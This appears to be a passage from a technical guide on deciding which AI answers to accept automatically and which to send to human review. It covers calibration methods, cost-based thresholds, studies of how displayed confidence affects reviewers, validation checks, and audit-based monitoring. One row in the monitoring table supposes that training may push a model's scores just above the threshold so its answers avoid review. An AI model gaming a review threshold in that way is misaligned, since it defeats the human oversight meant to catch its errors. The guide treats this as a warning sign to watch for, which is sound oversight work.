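| Logistic curve from old labels | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.230 |
| PAIC | 0.197 | 0.104 | 0.245 |
| Calibrated verifier | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.191 |
| Review everything | | 0.100 | 0.250 |

The logistic curve and PAIC have almost the same squared error, but which one costs less depends on the price of a review. The verifier has by far the lowest squared error, yet at the lower review price it costs more than reviewing every answer. It accepts 55% of the answers, and about 13% of those are wrong. At that price, accepting answers costs less than reviewing them only if fewer than 10% are wrong.

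In another test with the same model, a tiny change in scores near the threshold had an even larger effect. Refitting PAIC to harder problems hardly changed its squared error, but it lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Every score was then below the threshold of 0.9, so the share of answers accepted dropped from 73% to zero.

Someone who needs only one threshold can skip recalibration and choose the cutoff on the original score that gives the lowest cost on the labelled answers. When both approaches used the same labels, the direct cutoff had a lower average cost than a PAIC threshold in 23 of 24 comparisons on the second score. In the running example, every answer has the same stated confidence, so the direct approach means deciding separately for each subject whether to review its answers. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when costs differ between users or change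 over time.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

The cost rule routes each answer according to its score. Showing the score to a reader or reviewer is a separate choice, and it can change how carefully they check the answer.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often. Figures for the whole answer or for each step did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Figures for each step also led people to do fewer web searches and check fewer of the provided links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy,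 though the questions may have been too hard for laypeople to gain much from checking.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects how often they accept an AI system's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who disagreed with an AI system switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were most sure, though this analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an answer to evidence in research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it, so asking reviewers about trust can't replace measuring what they do.

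People may also learn to judge their own confidence better from a classifier whose displayed probabilities are less well calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with a classifier that was 94% accurate and displayed either its original, overly cautious probabilities, recalibrated ones or plain yes-or-no predictions. When they later worked without it, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated, with their squared calibration error falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. The experiment measured learning rather than decisions made with the classifier's help, so it doesn't justify using cautious scores for a review threshold.

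These experiments did not test professional reviewers working through answers below a threshold, but they suggest that displaying a score could change how reviewers check answers. If seeing 0.85 on a mathematics answer lowered the share of errors that reviewers catch to 60%, a review would prevent an expected loss of 8 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.72, which is less than its cost of 1. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they see the score is a simple precaution.

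### Checks before use

The final test needs marked answers that played no part in choosing the groups, fitting the scores or setting the threshold. They should be a random sample of live answers, and questions about the same document should not appear in both the fitting and test sets. The policy is ready for use if it passes these checks:

- In every subject that skips review, accuracy is above the threshold with the chosen level of confidence. If the true accuracy in history is 0.95, about 95 labels give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.875.
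- The total cost, including errors that reviewers miss, is lower than the cost of accepting everything, reviewing everything or using the best cutoff on the original score.
- The cost that the scores predict is close to the actual cost.
- Repeating the questions or rewording the request for confidence moves few answers across the threshold.
- An audit by date, length, format and other features that reviewers care about finds no large group of confident errors.
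- Reviewers catch as many deliberately planted errors as the cost calculation assumes.

A subject that fails the accuracy check can stay under review while the others go ahead.

### Monitoring and suspension

Once the policy is running, reviews continue to supply labels for mathematics and maritime law but not for history. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with the same one-sided feedback, where outcomes are visible only for cases sent to experts. A random audit of accepted answers supplies the missing labels. Auditing 5% of history answers adds 20 reviews per 820 questions, at a cost of 20. The audit catches one error on average, which saves 8, so the total cost rises from 580 to 592.

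Repeated checks can cause false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level would very likely raise at least one in a year even if nothing changed. A betting test avoids this problem here too. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.875 for each correct audited answer and by 1.875 for each wrong one, and suspends automatic acceptance if the stake reaches 20. As long as accuracy is at least 0.875, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks.

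The stake typically reaches 20 after about 17 audited answers if accuracy drops to 0.60, and after about 50 if it drops to 0.75. At a 5% audit rate, it takes 1,000 history answers to get 50 audited ones, so a subject where errors are serious may need a higher rate. A drop to 0.85 will usually go unnoticed, but the average loss from accepting those answers is only 0.2 per answer higher than from reviewing them. The stake should restart every month because it shrinks during a long run of correct answers, which would delay a later alarm. The 5% limit then applies to each month separately.

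Other signs can appear before the audit has enough data:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model, or a fixed set of questions produces a new pattern of scores | The labels describe a different model |
| Many new questions fit none of the listed groups | No labels support their scores |
| Scores gather just above the threshold | Training may be rewarding answers that avoid review |
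| More replies arrive without a readable score | The prompt or output format has changed |
| Reviewers find far fewer errors than the scores predict | The model has improved, or reviewers have become less careful |
| The review queue keeps growing | A review now costs more than the threshold assumes |

Planted errors can show which of the two explanations accounts for a fall in the number of errors found. The threshold needs to be reset if the queue grows. When the model is replaced, automatic acceptance should stop in every subject until the new version passes the same checks.

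Suspending acceptance of history answers raises the subject's cost from 160 to 400 per 820 questions. People then mark every history answer, so the 95 labels needed for a new accuracy check arrive within about 200 questions.
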